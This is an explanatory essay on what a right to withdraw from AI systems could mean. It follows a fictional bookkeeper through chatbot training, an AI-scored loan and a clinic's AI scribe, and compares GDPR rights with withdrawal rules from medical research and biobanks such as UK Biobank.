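# A right to withdraw from AI systems: what it could mean in practice

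## What people might want to withdraw from

A right to withdraw from artificial intelligence (AI) would let people end their part in making or running AI systems. The idea comes from medical research, where volunteers can leave a study at any time. Elsewhere, people have various settings, request forms and legal entitlements, and they often call all of these "opting out". One person might turn off a setting in an app, another might ask a company to delete a file, and a third might insist that a bank employee review a loan application that a computer turned down. Each act affects something different, and people can easily do one and believe they have done the others.

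Marit Claes is a fictional bookkeeper in Ghent, Belgium, whose experiences with AI over the past year are ordinary. Because she lives in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, protects her. Since January she has asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, questions, including some about her divorce and her bad back. In spring, a bank rejected her loan application after an AI system scored it. In October, her doctor asked whether an AI tool could record her visit and write up the notes. She agreed, but regretted it on the way home.

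### Four ways AI reaches a person

Marit's chats can help to train a model, the large set of numbers an AI system uses to produce its output. OpenAI trains on conversations from its services for individuals unless the user opts out, and on those of business customers only if they opt in, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Such defaults can change. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of 28 policy documents from six chatbot developers, reports that until September 2025 Anthropic trained on chats with its assistant Claude only if the user had explicitly agreed. The company has since switched to using consumer chats unless the user opts out, according to *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025).

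AI also comes inside services that people use for some other reason. Marit went to the clinic about her back, and the note-taking tool came with the appointment. NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026) answers a letter from an American patient who, unlike Marit, was asked about an AI scribe, said yes, and felt "a little freaked out" afterwards. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about AI in their care, but few seem to be told. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares further figures from the same Pew survey with an American Medical Association (AMA) survey of physicians. In the Pew survey, 16% of adults said that a provider had ever used AI in their care and 46% did not know, while 81% of physicians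 told the AMA that they use AI in their practices. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the AMA counted 17 different uses and its 81% includes 9% who were not sure which ones their practices had. Even so, many patients cannot decline the tool because they do not know it is there. Those who do know may have little control over what it produces. A Washington judge ruled that patients have no right to exam-room audio because it serves administrative purposes, much as handwritten notes do, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

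The loan differs from the earlier cases because an AI system made or shaped a decision about Marit. She wants somebody to reconsider that decision, and has no particular wish to delete her bank's files. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) uses lending to show how an agreement can end up hurting the person who gave it. Borrowers consent to the collection of their financial histories, lenders train scoring systems on those histories, and the scores later narrow the same borrowers' access to credit, housing or work.

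Finally, organisations apply AI to data that a person never gave them. Pistilli and Trevelin describe Clearview AI, a company that gathered billions of photographs from social media and other sites without telling the people in them, and used them to build a facial recognition tool that police forces adopted. If Marit's running club posted a group photo, her face could be in that collection, and she would have no account to close or setting to change. Organisations can also use data that people did share to infer things they never disclosed. The American retailer Target worked out which customers were pregnant from purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products, and sent them advertisements for baby goods. One father learned of his teenage daughter's pregnancy that way.

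### How data becomes a model

What Marit can take back depends on where her words have gone. Developers first collect material for training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources: openly accessible web pages, material from partners, and what users, hired trainers and researchers supply. Developers then filter this material, convert it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assemble a training set. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives a scale of trillions of tokens.

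Few developers document the steps as fully as the Swiss public institutions behind the Apertus models. They trained the first generation, released in September 2025, on 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project treats a website whose owner has told crawlers to keep out through robots.txt, a small file of instructions for automated visitors. If the owner opts out this year, the project also discards copies of the pages that earlier crawls collected. This policy is generous, but it leaves two gaps for Marit. The file expresses only the site owner's wishes, so the owner of a forum where she once posted would decide for her. And the newer Apertus models start from the trained weights of the older ones, so a page dropped from the new data may still influence them.

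Training turns the collection into a model. The model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and its early predictions are close to random. In OpenAI's example, the model predicts the next word in "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The training program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. This process repeats across millions of sentences. In further rounds, called post-training, developers train the model to follow instructions and answer in the manner they want.

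The trained weights are far too small to be a copy of the training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, more than two hundred times as much. The researchers trained small models on random strings to measure how much a model can memorise. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that rate held for the 8-billion-parameter model, which is several times larger than any they tested, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or about a two-thousandth of its training text. So the model has no separate record of Marit's sentences. Her sentences slightly changed numbers that a vast quantity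 of other people's sentences also changed.

OpenAI goes further and states that its models keep no copies of the training data. This fairly describes the design, but developers' own precautions show that some text survives. OpenAI removes duplicates from its data to lower the risk that a model will repeat them. Xu and colleagues train with the Goldfish loss, which skips a random portion of the words that the model would otherwise learn to predict, so that it cannot memorise passages. Morris and colleagues found that their models memorised individual examples until they reached capacity and only then began to learn general patterns. Most of what Marit wrote therefore probably survives only as a contribution to general patterns, though an unusual or often repeated passage might survive as text. Whether weights that hold such traces contain personal data is legally disputed, and the answer directly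 affects what withdrawal can undo.

Marit's conversations do not change a deployed model's weights as she types. The company stores them in an ordinary database under her account. When she deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and detached it from her account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details from one conversation into later ones, stores its saved entries separately. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that a memory may remain after a user deletes the chat it came from, so the user has to delete both. Retention periods vary between companies, and in autumn 2025 *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* found standard terms from 30 days to five years.

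Her account of the divorce could therefore exist in four forms: a stored chat, a saved memory, an item in a training set, and a faint influence on the weights of a later model. She can delete the chat and the memory herself in a few minutes. If she opts out of training, OpenAI's promise covers only new conversations, and no setting lets her remove the account's influence from the weights.

### Exit, opt-out, withdrawal, objection and erasure

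Five terms separate the acts that "opting out" runs together.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Ceasing to use a service, or ceasing to be subject to a system | Marit closes her ChatGPT account. |
| Opt-out | A rule that includes a person unless he or she says no | Marit switches off the setting that lets OpenAI train on her chats. |
| Withdrawal | Ending a participation that one had agreed to, or that had already begun | Marit tells her doctor that the AI tool may no longer record her visits. |
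| Objection | The legal right to demand that an organisation stop using one's data where it never relied on consent | Marit demands that OpenAI stop using the posts she once wrote on a public forum. |
| Erasure | Deletion of data already held | Marit asks the clinic to delete the October recording. |

Doing one of these does not accomplish another. If Marit tells her doctor to stop recording, the October audio remains stored until she also asks for it to be erased. If she only asks for the audio to be erased, the tool may run again at her next visit. Of the five, exit can have the least effect on a person's data. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* notes that companies keep some users' feedback for three to ten years even if the user deletes the account.

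Four articles of the GDPR come close to a right to withdraw from AI systems. Article 7(3), part of *Conditions for consent*, lets people withdraw consent at any time, though this does not make earlier use of their data unlawful. The other three are in Chapter III, which Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, publishes as *Rights of the data subject*. Article 17 gives a right to erasure on listed grounds, including withdrawn consent where no other legal basis remains, with exceptions for purposes such as free expression and research. Article 21 lets people object to uses of their data that rest on an organisation's "legitimate interests" or on a public task, and the organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. Article 22 gives a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.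 This is the GDPR's closest equivalent to a right to exit a system, but it also has exceptions, including for decisions necessary for a contract.

Which of these Marit can use depends on the legal basis the company chose for handling personal data before she arrived. Consent is only one of several possible bases. OpenAI relies on legitimate interests for its use of personal information in training data, so Marit has no consent to withdraw, which leaves her the right to object under Article 21. OpenAI must then show compelling grounds for continuing, but it also makes the first assessment of her request, case by case, and weighs it against considerations such as freedom of expression.

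The EU may soon settle, in the companies' favour, whether AI developers can process personal data without consent. Many already do so on the basis of legitimate interest, though lawyers have disputed this. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A new article would state that developers may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for AI (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The text is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to fix its own position only in February 2027.

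### Switching it off or staying away

Kane (2026) draws on research ethics in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, an essay for the research institute Data & Society. Before a study begins, researchers tell participants its purpose, procedures and risks, and how they will protect the data. In nearly all studies, participants can also revoke their consent at any time. Kane asks whether anyone who uses an AI-powered platform has comparable control over where their information goes.

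People are usually advised to turn off the settings that collect data or not to use the product, which Kane calls "false or incongruent choices". Changing settings fails because companies can combine data from other sources to fill the gap. For example, a person may turn off location on a social media app while it stays on for a rideshare app. Abstaining fails because someone who gives up a smartphone for privacy also loses a good deal of contact with friends and neighbours.

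The argument fits some parts of Marit's year better than others. Her ChatGPT settings stop OpenAI from training on her future chats, though they don't undo past training, and she could stop using the assistant without losing much. Kane's point is harder to answer at the bank and the clinic, where she has no such setting and abstaining would mean going without the loan or without treatment for her back. Kane does not present research consent as a finished model either. In some studies, scientists use machine learning on smartphone records, such as call logs and screen time, to predict mental health conditions, and they often cannot explain to participants how the system reaches its inferences.

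Still, research ethics has spent decades working out matters that the two remedies don't address, including what people keep after they leave, whether they may leave in part, and what happens to samples and data that scientists have already used. It is unclear how many of those answers apply when a person wants to leave a chatbot, a credit score or the software that writes up a visit to the doctor.

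## Why medical research lets people leave, and which reasons hold for AI

The right to leave a study at any time grew out of a much narrower rule that let people leave experiments they could no longer bear. Later authors broadened it to include anyone who changes their mind, mostly without explaining why. The reasons for the right matter for AI because they determine how far it should extend beyond medicine.

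### From Nuremberg to the no-penalty standard

After the Second World War, American judges at Nuremberg tried doctors who had experimented on prisoners of the Nazi regime. Their judgment contained ten rules for experiments on people, now known as the Nuremberg Code. One rule allowed a subject to end the experiment if his physical or mental state made continuing seem impossible to him. Another required the scientist in charge to stop if he had good reason to expect injury, disability or death. Neither rule allowed a subject to leave simply because he no longer wanted to take part.

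*The evolution of withdrawal* (2014), by Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues, traces how this condition disappeared. The 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's guide for doctors and ethics committees, requires researchers to tell people that they may withdraw consent "at any time without reprisal". The mention of reprisal addresses a problem that the Nuremberg judges did not. Many research subjects are also patients, and they may fear losing their care if they leave a study.

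The Common Rule, the US regulation for research that federal agencies conduct or support, contains the same protection. Researchers must tell participants that they may stop at any time "without penalty or loss of benefits to which the subject is ..." (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015). Under this no-penalty standard, participants who leave keep everything they were otherwise entitled to. They also do not have to give a reason, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *346. Consent and Early Withdrawal or Cessation of Participation* (2021).

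The no-penalty standard protects volunteers more than mere permission to leave would. Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, point out that American courts do not ordinarily force anyone to carry out a contract, so researchers could not hold a volunteer in a trial even without the standard. But a court can make someone who breaks a contract pay compensation, and the standard rules out that kind of cost for volunteers who leave.

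What the rule against penalties forbids depends on what the person was "otherwise entitled" to. Volunteers who leave a trial are not penalized when they stop receiving the experimental drug, just as people who quit a job are not penalized when their wages stop. Schaefer and Wertheimer would also let researchers pay a bonus only to those who finish, ask people why they are leaving, and reject someone from a new trial for dropping out of an earlier one. Withholding ordinary medical treatment would be a penalty, because patients were entitled to it before the study began.

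The same test gives different results for Marit's clinic, her chat assistant and her bank. She is entitled to treatment for her back whether or not an AI tool records the visit, so the standard applies unchanged at the clinic. The World Patients Alliance (2026) reports that a speaker at a March 2026 meeting in São Paulo asked for this on behalf of patients, saying people should be able to withdraw or modify consent to the use of their health data without losing access to healthcare. OpenAI does not owe Marit a chat assistant, so on Schaefer and Wertheimer's reading, it could keep its best features for people who allow training without penalizing anyone.

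At the bank, she has no right to a loan, but she has a fair claim to have her application considered on the same terms as other people's. Whether a slower decision by a human employee would count as a penalty is a separate dispute. The bank might also treat a refusal to be scored as a bad sign, as researchers may treat a history of dropping out of studies, and few applicants would then dare to refuse. The no-penalty standard therefore needs changes before it can apply to commercial services, and someone, most likely a legislator, first has to decide what customers are entitled to.

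### Three justifications that fail

Schaefer and Wertheimer reject three popular explanations of the right before they offer their own. The research ethicist Robert Levine suggested that volunteers do something for the good of others that nobody could demand of them, so they may stop whenever they like. But a person can take on an obligation by starting something optional. Someone who agrees to help a friend move a bureau should not let go halfway down the stairs. Schaefer and Wertheimer also think that people may have some duty to take part in research, in which case taking part is not purely a gift. Levine conceded that the argument has problems. It barely applies to AI, because Marit typed her questions to get answers and applied to the bank to get money.

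Another explanation is that research, like sex, needs consent throughout. Schaefer and Wertheimer reply with the example of a furniture maker who promises a hotel 500 beds by 1 June and agrees to pay a penalty for late delivery. If he had to keep consenting freely until the beds arrived, the penalty would be illegitimate, and so would most commercial contracts. Anyone who accepts the penalty still has to explain why research needs continual consent, as sex does, when making furniture does not. The GDPR's right to withdraw consent comes close to continual consent, but it does not help Marit with OpenAI, which does not rely on consent for training.

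The third reason is that a right to leave encourages people to sign up, as generous refunds encourage people to shop. That may be true, but then no rule is necessary, because researchers would offer the right whenever it suited them, just as shops choose their own refund policies, which vary widely. AI companies already set their defaults for training on customers' data to suit their interests. OpenAI's default protects business customers more than individuals, and Anthropic loosened its default for consumers in 2025. When the right depends on a company's interests, customers with less bargaining power get weaker terms, and those terms can change.

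### Five reasons, tested on chats and a loan

People routinely accept penalties for backing out of a concert, changing an airline ticket or cashing in a savings certificate early, so Schaefer and Wertheimer look for features that set research apart and find five. None is strictly necessary, and they reinforce one another, so the right can still hold without one or two of them, though it becomes weaker.

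For Marit's chats, withdrawal here means that OpenAI does not train on anything she writes afterward. For the loan, it means that the bank decides without the AI score.

| Reason for a right to withdraw | Chats used for training | AI-scored loan |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetry | Holds | Holds |
| Uncertainty | Holds | Weakens |
| Inability to hedge | Weakens | Weakens |
| Bodily integrity | Drops out | Drops out |
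| Public trust | Weakens | Holds |

Researchers know far more than volunteers about a study's procedures and risks, an imbalance called information asymmetry. An unscrupulous researcher could exploit this, and even an honest one cannot close the gap with a consent form. The right to leave protects volunteers when the ethics committee misses a problem. OpenAI and the bank have a similar advantage over Marit. Her knowledge of training comes from OpenAI's help pages, and she may know nothing about how the bank's system reached her score.

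However, a failsafe is useful only to people who notice that something is wrong. A volunteer in a drug trial can feel sick and leave, but Marit won't notice when a training run uses her chats. She did notice the bank's refusal, but she lacks an explanation for it, and leaving would not give her one. Schaefer and Wertheimer mention that courts sometimes release an ill-informed party from a contract that has led to substantial harm. They think this imbalance in knowledge is so pervasive in research that volunteers need protection in advance. For a loan, a remedy after the decision may be enough.

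The burdens of a study also vary so much from person to person that even a careful volunteer can badly misjudge them. American law protects shoppers from a similar misjudgement by giving them three days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door salesman, who may not offer a discount for giving up that right. When Marit wrote about her divorce, she could not have known which models OpenAI would train on the conversation, or whether a passage might resurface. Her uncertainty may be worse than that of a volunteer, who usually finds out how unpleasant a study is while there is still time to leave. This reason is weaker for the loan, because every applicant knows that a bank may say no, though few know which data will count against them.

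Researchers can protect themselves against dropouts by recruiting more people than they need. Volunteers cannot spread their risk over dozens of trials or buy insurance against discomfort. OpenAI is even better protected than the researchers, because one person's withdrawal from a collection of trillions of tokens has practically no effect on it. But Marit, unlike a trial volunteer, can limit her risk by leaving out names, not mentioning the divorce, or switching off training before she starts. Using several assistants would not help, because more companies would then hold information about her. With the loan, she can reduce her risk by applying to other banks, unless they all rely on the same scores.

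Bodily integrity is not a reason for a right to withdraw from a chat or a credit score, since neither touches anyone's body. Most societies protect the body more strictly than property, so governments may tax people's income but may not take their kidneys. For the same reason, Schaefer and Wertheimer do not want volunteers to have to choose between another invasive procedure and a fine. Without bodily integrity, the arguments from ignorance and misjudgement are also weaker, because both problems worry Schaefer and Wertheimer more when the consequences are physical. Even so, they think the right might be justified without it, and they give the three-day cooling-off period as an example of a right to withdraw that does not involve the body.

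The last reason is public trust. American research rules came out of scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men untreated for decades. A right to leave reassures people that researchers will not treat them that way, which benefits the public because medicine needs volunteers. A chatbot developer that includes everyone by default needs no volunteers, and it is harder to show that the public benefits from its next model than from a new drug.

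Trust matters more in lending, because people who need credit cannot simply avoid lenders. But Schaefer and Wertheimer insist on also counting what the public loses when people withdraw. Applicants with the worst records would gain most from dropping the score, and banks could pass their losses on to other borrowers.

For the chats, enough of the reasons from medical research still hold to support a right to stop contributing at any time, though a somewhat weaker one than in medicine. For the loan, the reasons that still hold are that Marit cannot see how the system works and that the public needs to trust it. Both are better arguments for an explanation and a review by a person than for a right to leave.

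All five reasons also assume a volunteer who read a consent form that an ethics committee had approved. Companies do not have to submit their terms of use to such a committee. The right to leave, which is a backup in research, would therefore be one of the main protections for AI users. It would be more important than in research and would also have to do more.

Most people whose words or faces are in AI data never agreed to anything. If Clearview collected a photo of Marit that her running club had posted, no one asked her first, so she has no mistaken agreement to withdraw from. Three of Schaefer and Wertheimer's reasons (information asymmetry, uncertainty and hedging) are about protecting people from agreements they could not properly judge, so they do not fit her complaint that the company used her picture without asking.

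### Data that researchers already hold

A volunteer may finish a trial and later ask the researchers to destroy the data or blood samples. Schaefer and Wertheimer think their five reasons for a right to withdraw do not support this request. The volunteer faces no further procedures or unpleasant surprises, so the request is about control over information. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets researchers review data they collected before a participant withdrew.

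Schaefer and Wertheimer reject as implausible the Irish Council for Bioethics' argument that a person's biometric data, such as fingerprints, is an intrinsic part of that person and deserves the same protection as the body. They reason that touching someone without consent is different from passing on information about them. Even physical material loses its special status once it leaves the body. They note that people at the barber's don't think of their hair on the floor as part of themselves.

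If they are right, Marit's case for stopping future training does not automatically support deleting her old chats. She would need other grounds, and Schaefer and Wertheimer consider three.

Privacy is the most promising reason for letting people withdraw their chats. The concern is thought to be minor when researchers have removed identifying details, but greater when a study must link its data to people's current medical records. Chats about a divorce and a bad back, stored under Marit's account, are closer to the linked records. Privacy is a much weaker reason for removing the faint influence of those chats on a model's weights.

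Discrimination is a better reason for withdrawal in the loan case, since a person's financial history can shut them out of credit, housing or work. But the law that Schaefer and Wertheimer cite, the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, restricts what employers and health insurers may do with genetic information, whether or not anyone withdraws it. A similar rule for lending would limit which data a bank may consider, and Marit would not have to withdraw anything.

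Ownership is the hardest reason to apply to AI. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court rejected the view that people have a property right in tissue that doctors have removed. Schaefer and Wertheimer reply that a court ruling does not settle the ethical question. But ownership would be an odd basis for a right to change one's mind, because owners can normally sell their property for good. If Marit owned her chats, she might be paid for them and then be unable to take them back.

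Other ethicists have taken a more generous view of withdrawal from biobanks, which store samples and health data for many future studies. They found no explicit argument for a right to withdraw in the guidelines they examined, but judged the arguments against such a right inconclusive. They concluded that autonomy, privacy, personal integrity and trust in medical research are together sufficient reasons to let donors withdraw consent to research on their samples.

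Part of this disagreement is about labels, since Schaefer and Wertheimer accept that privacy might justify a right to remove data and only deny that it follows from the right to stop taking part. The substantive disagreement is over whether people's control of their information is worth protecting even when nobody expects harm. If it is, donors don't have to explain why they are leaving; otherwise, the case for withdrawal depends on how serious the privacy risks are.

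Training on chats is more like running a biobank than a drug trial. Melham and colleagues observe that the main danger for biobank donors is the disclosure of sensitive information, and that the research has no fixed end. Donors therefore agree to a system of rules and let others decide on each use. Marit also cannot know which future models her chats will help train. But a biobank typically has an ethics committee that reviews outside researchers' requests for its material, and no comparable body looks after Marit's interests.

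New uses also seem to worry donors. *If you give them your little finger* (Ursin, Ytterhus and colleagues, 2020) revisited focus groups from 16 years earlier with people who had stayed in a biobank and people who had left. Both groups feared what researchers might one day do with their material, but those who left had lost trust. A few focus groups cannot show how common this is.

Surveys suggest that support for a right to withdraw varies a good deal. *Cancer patient perceptions on the ethical and legal issues related to biobanking* reports that 62.6% of patients wanted to be able to withdraw at any time, and cites a study of 600 Egyptian patients in which 28.8% did. Such surveys bear on the argument from trust, which depends partly on what the public expects, but they can't settle what people are owed.

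International rules for doctors already go further than Schaefer and Wertheimer's five reasons would justify. The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* (2016) lets people ask at any time to have their identifiable data withdrawn from a health database. Withdrawal applies only to future use, and people lose the option once the data can no longer identify them. If the same rule governed chat services, then before the next training run Marit could withdraw the conversations stored under her name.

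The World Medical Association is revising the declaration, and its members do not treat consent as the only possible safeguard. The programme for its *Fourth Open Expert Meeting on the Revision of the WMA Declaration* (2026), held in September, included sessions on how Nordic countries justify their extensive use of health data and on how to maintain safeguards beyond consent. The revision could matter outside hospitals because the data in question include data for developing AI (Espí, 2026, *Ethics in Data-driven Research*).

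### Signing the right away

Suppose a chat service added a term under which users give up any right to stop it from training on their conversations. The term's legitimacy would depend on whether people may waive a right to withdraw, and ethicists disagree about this even in medicine.

*Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (Chwang, 2008) argues that volunteers may sometimes give up their right to leave a study. Chwang imagines a safe drug that raises the level of oxygen in the blood. Volunteers take it and wear a clip on one finger for five minutes while a device measures the effect. The drug is so expensive that the researcher cannot afford to lose a single measurement, so the study cannot take place without a guarantee that everyone will keep the clip on. If the volunteers understand this and want to take part, Chwang sees no reason to forbid them from promising to stay.

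One objection is that the promise becomes coercive once a volunteer wants to leave. Chwang answers that this ignores the earlier agreement, just as a tenant who moves out early may owe the remaining rent and few people call that coercion. Another objection is that people are safer if they cannot give the right away. But the power to trade away a right is valuable, and if autonomy is a reason for letting people leave, it is also a reason for letting them bind themselves. Chwang accepts that an irreversible choice calls for greater certainty that the person wants it. His claim is about morality, and he leaves open whether the law should allow such waivers, since checking each one might cost too much or invite abuse.

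The part of Chwang's argument most relevant to commercial services concerns bargaining power. Some rights protect people only if nobody can waive them. For example, if employers can ask for a ten-hour day, workers who wanted the option of longer hours for more money may all end up working ten hours for the old daily wage. Chwang doubts that this would happen in research, because most volunteers can "take it or leave it" and researchers struggle to find enough of them. He makes exceptions for patients whose last hope is a trial and for people who take part in studies for a living.

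Schaefer and Wertheimer think volunteers are in a weaker position than that. Volunteers cannot negotiate the terms of a consent form, so researchers could require everyone to waive the right to withdraw. The right would then protect people about as well as a minimum wage that workers may agree to forgo. Both views are partly right, because a single volunteer cannot change the form, but enough volunteers can refuse to sign it to put pressure on researchers. AI users cannot change a company's terms either, and how easily they can refuse them depends on the service.

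Even so, Schaefer and Wertheimer allow exceptions. They describe a trial that is worthless unless people complete a questionnaire 1, 6 and 12 months after treatment. The researchers might take a deposit and return it when volunteers submit their last answers, since the volunteers face no physical risk by then. CU Anschutz's *Should Participants in Clinical Trials Be Able to Withdraw from Passive Follow-Up?* (2021) summarises a similar proposal by Warren Capell, Matthew Wynia and their co-authors. They would allow mandatory passive follow-up, which requires nothing further from participants, if researchers tell people about it before they join. In both examples, the study needs complete data and staying places little burden on participants.

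A chat service cannot make the same argument, because OpenAI already serves people who have opted out of training, so the assistant evidently works without their conversations. That leaves Chwang's case for a fair exchange, such as a lower price in return for a permanent right to train on a user's conversations. He could accept that exchange for Marit, who could stop using the assistant without losing much, if the company told her plainly what she was giving up and offered something worth having. A clause buried in the terms of use would not meet his condition that the choice be informed.

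The bank's case is different. If Marit needs the loan and other banks copy the term, she isn't free to refuse it, so Chwang's reply to the argument about working hours no longer works.

McConnell (2010), in *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, takes the opposite side. He argues that volunteers may want to withdraw even after completing a survey, because they have come to object to the study on moral grounds and do not want to be complicit in it. He also cites the view that the law will not recognise a patient's advance agreement not to sue for malpractice, because such a waiver is against public policy.

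Complicity, which is not among Schaefer and Wertheimer's five reasons, may be a stronger reason to allow withdrawal from AI than from medical research. A study usually has a stated purpose, but companies can use a general-purpose model in ways that nobody had listed when Marit typed her questions. If she learns that banks use a model trained on her chats to score loan applicants, she might want no further part in it, even if the chats never harm her. On McConnell's view, a company should not be able to make her sign away that objection in advance.

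## Tiered consent and partial withdrawal

Marit might object to banks using a model trained on her chats but be glad if the same chats improved a translation tool. If she can only stay or leave entirely, she can't act on both preferences. Medical researchers can handle such mixed wishes with tiered consent, which asks people separately about different uses when they join, and partial withdrawal, which lets them later leave some parts of a study and stay in others. The two work best together, because people who chose between uses when they joined lose much of the benefit of that choice if they can later only leave altogether.

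### Specific, broad, tiered and dynamic consent

Suppose Marit's hospital asks to keep some of her blood for research. Under specific consent, she agrees to one described study, perhaps on the causes of back pain, and researchers must ask again before they use the blood for anything else. This suits a time-limited experiment, but not a biobank, which keeps samples for studies that nobody has designed yet.

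Under broad consent, Marit agrees once to future research that neither she nor the hospital can yet describe, and the hospital promises to follow stated oversight rules. Under tiered consent, the hospital lists several uses and she answers for each, so she could say yes to universities and no to drug companies. Dynamic consent lets her review and change her answers over time, usually on a website. A biobank can combine these models, for example by asking for broad consent to health research and a separate yes or no on commercial use.

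| Model | What Marit agrees to | How she changes her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | One described study | She leaves that study. |
| Broad consent | Future studies that fit the biobank's rules | She leaves the biobank, or chooses one of a few levels of exit. |
| Tiered consent | Each listed use to which she says yes | She takes back one answer, if the biobank can act on it. |
| Dynamic consent | Whatever she has currently selected | She changes her selection, and may change it back. |

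Letting people reverse a withdrawal would be a significant change from ordinary practice. Melham and colleagues note that withdrawal from a biobank is irreversible at every level. They would let participants return to an earlier level, so that someone with a new baby or a sick parent could take a break from a long study without leaving it for good.

European law already favours tiered consent. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that, under the GDPR, an organisation that wants consent for several purposes must obtain it separately for each. That rule doesn't help Marit when a company relies on legitimate interests instead of consent, as OpenAI does for training. The terms she accepted when she opened her account look more like broad consent, since they cover models that did not yet exist. But they lack the oversight rules that are also part of broad consent, and that provide most of the protection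 in a biobank.

### Agreeing to a system of governance

Melham and colleagues argue that biobank donors hand over both their sample, with its data, and the right to judge who may use it and for what. Donors and researchers never meet, so the biobank decides who gets access under its own rules, which may include an ethics committee's review of each request, peer review and a funder's approval. Consent to a biobank is therefore "consent to a regime of governance". If this is right, donors can validly consent without foreseeing every study, but the biobank has to have good rules and follow them.

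A dispute at UK Biobank tested this argument. The biobank recruited half a million people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, and they agreed to let it follow their medical records. It later wanted to use biopsy tissue that hospitals had stored as part of those records. The regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, replied that people who consent should not be surprised by what happens to their contributions. About half of the participants in a UK Biobank survey had not realised that their records might include tissue, so the regulator thought the biobank might have to ask for consent again.

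For *The research relationship*, Thompson, Lyle and colleagues (2025) held 12 focus groups with 94 UK Biobank participants. Some already knew that their records might include tissue and others had never considered it, but they supported its use either way and did not want another consent form. They worried that repeated requests would cost money, slow research down and annoy people into leaving. One predicted that people would "get bored and just go yeah it's OK". They also thought UK Biobank was better able than they were to judge which studies were ethical. Thompson and colleagues conclude that biobanks should focus on communication and oversight, and that more elaborate consent would not give participants what they want. They still expect some new kinds of investigation to need fresh consent.

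The 94 participants had stayed in UK Biobank for more than a decade and then volunteered to talk about it. Ninety were white, and a UK Biobank staff member attended every session to answer questions. The sessions did not include people who had lost trust, like the leavers whom Ursin and colleagues studied. The findings show that loyal participants can be content to delegate, but they are weaker evidence about everyone else.

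Their confidence also depended on UK Biobank's record. One participant mentioned not having noticed any scandal since the project began. In April 2026, sellers offered de-identified UK Biobank data on Xianyu, Alibaba's Chinese consumer marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) traced three listings to research projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the lead researcher reported that someone not registered on the project had exported the data through a colleague's account. Since 2024, UK Biobank had mostly required researchers to work on its own online platform and had barred them from downloading participants' records, but it had no system for checking whether the results they exported contained those records. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

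Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the incident to argue against relying on review before access. Inoue thinks oversight should continue for as long as anyone holds the data, and institutions should answer for what happens downstream. This both strengthens the idea of consent to governance and makes it more demanding. If donors agreed to a set of rules and the institution fails to enforce them, it has not delivered what they agreed to, and they need to be told and be able to leave. UK Biobank did write to participants so that they could decide whether to stay. It could still reach about 425,000 people, and its contact centre received 1,716 calls and emails about the incident between 23 April and 22 May. It described the number of withdrawal requests as relatively low, which could mean that participants still trusted it or that they saw little point in withdrawing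 data that others might already have copied.

Chat services ask for the same delegation, but no outside committee can refuse a use on Marit's behalf. Broad consent therefore fails for chat services as they now operate. It could work if an independent body could refuse new uses and users heard about its decisions. The Human Tissue Authority's test would apply fairly easily to chat services, where a company should ask again before it does something with people's chats that would surprise them.

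### Leaving in part

UK Biobank offers three ways out, and each includes everything in the one before it.

| Choice | Contact with the participant | New information from health records | Use of existing data and samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| No further access | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| No further use | Stops | Stops | Stops, and UK Biobank destroys them |

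Even the fullest exit applies only to future research and doesn't undo analyses that scientists have already done.

According to UK Biobank, about 10,000 of its roughly 500,000 participants have asked it not to contact them but still allow research on their samples and data, and about 2,000 have withdrawn fully. So about five in six of those who withdrew at least partly still contribute in some way. The 10,000 probably includes both people who chose "no further contact" and people who chose "no further access", because both options fit that description. The second group is likely smaller. UK Biobank's *Reason lost to follow-up* (2017) lists 1,296 people in total. According to its *Documentation on the lost-to-follow-up variable* (2017), the categories include people who emigrated or whom the health service lost track of, as well as those who no longer allow access to their records. So at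 most 1,296 people had chosen "no further access" at that time.

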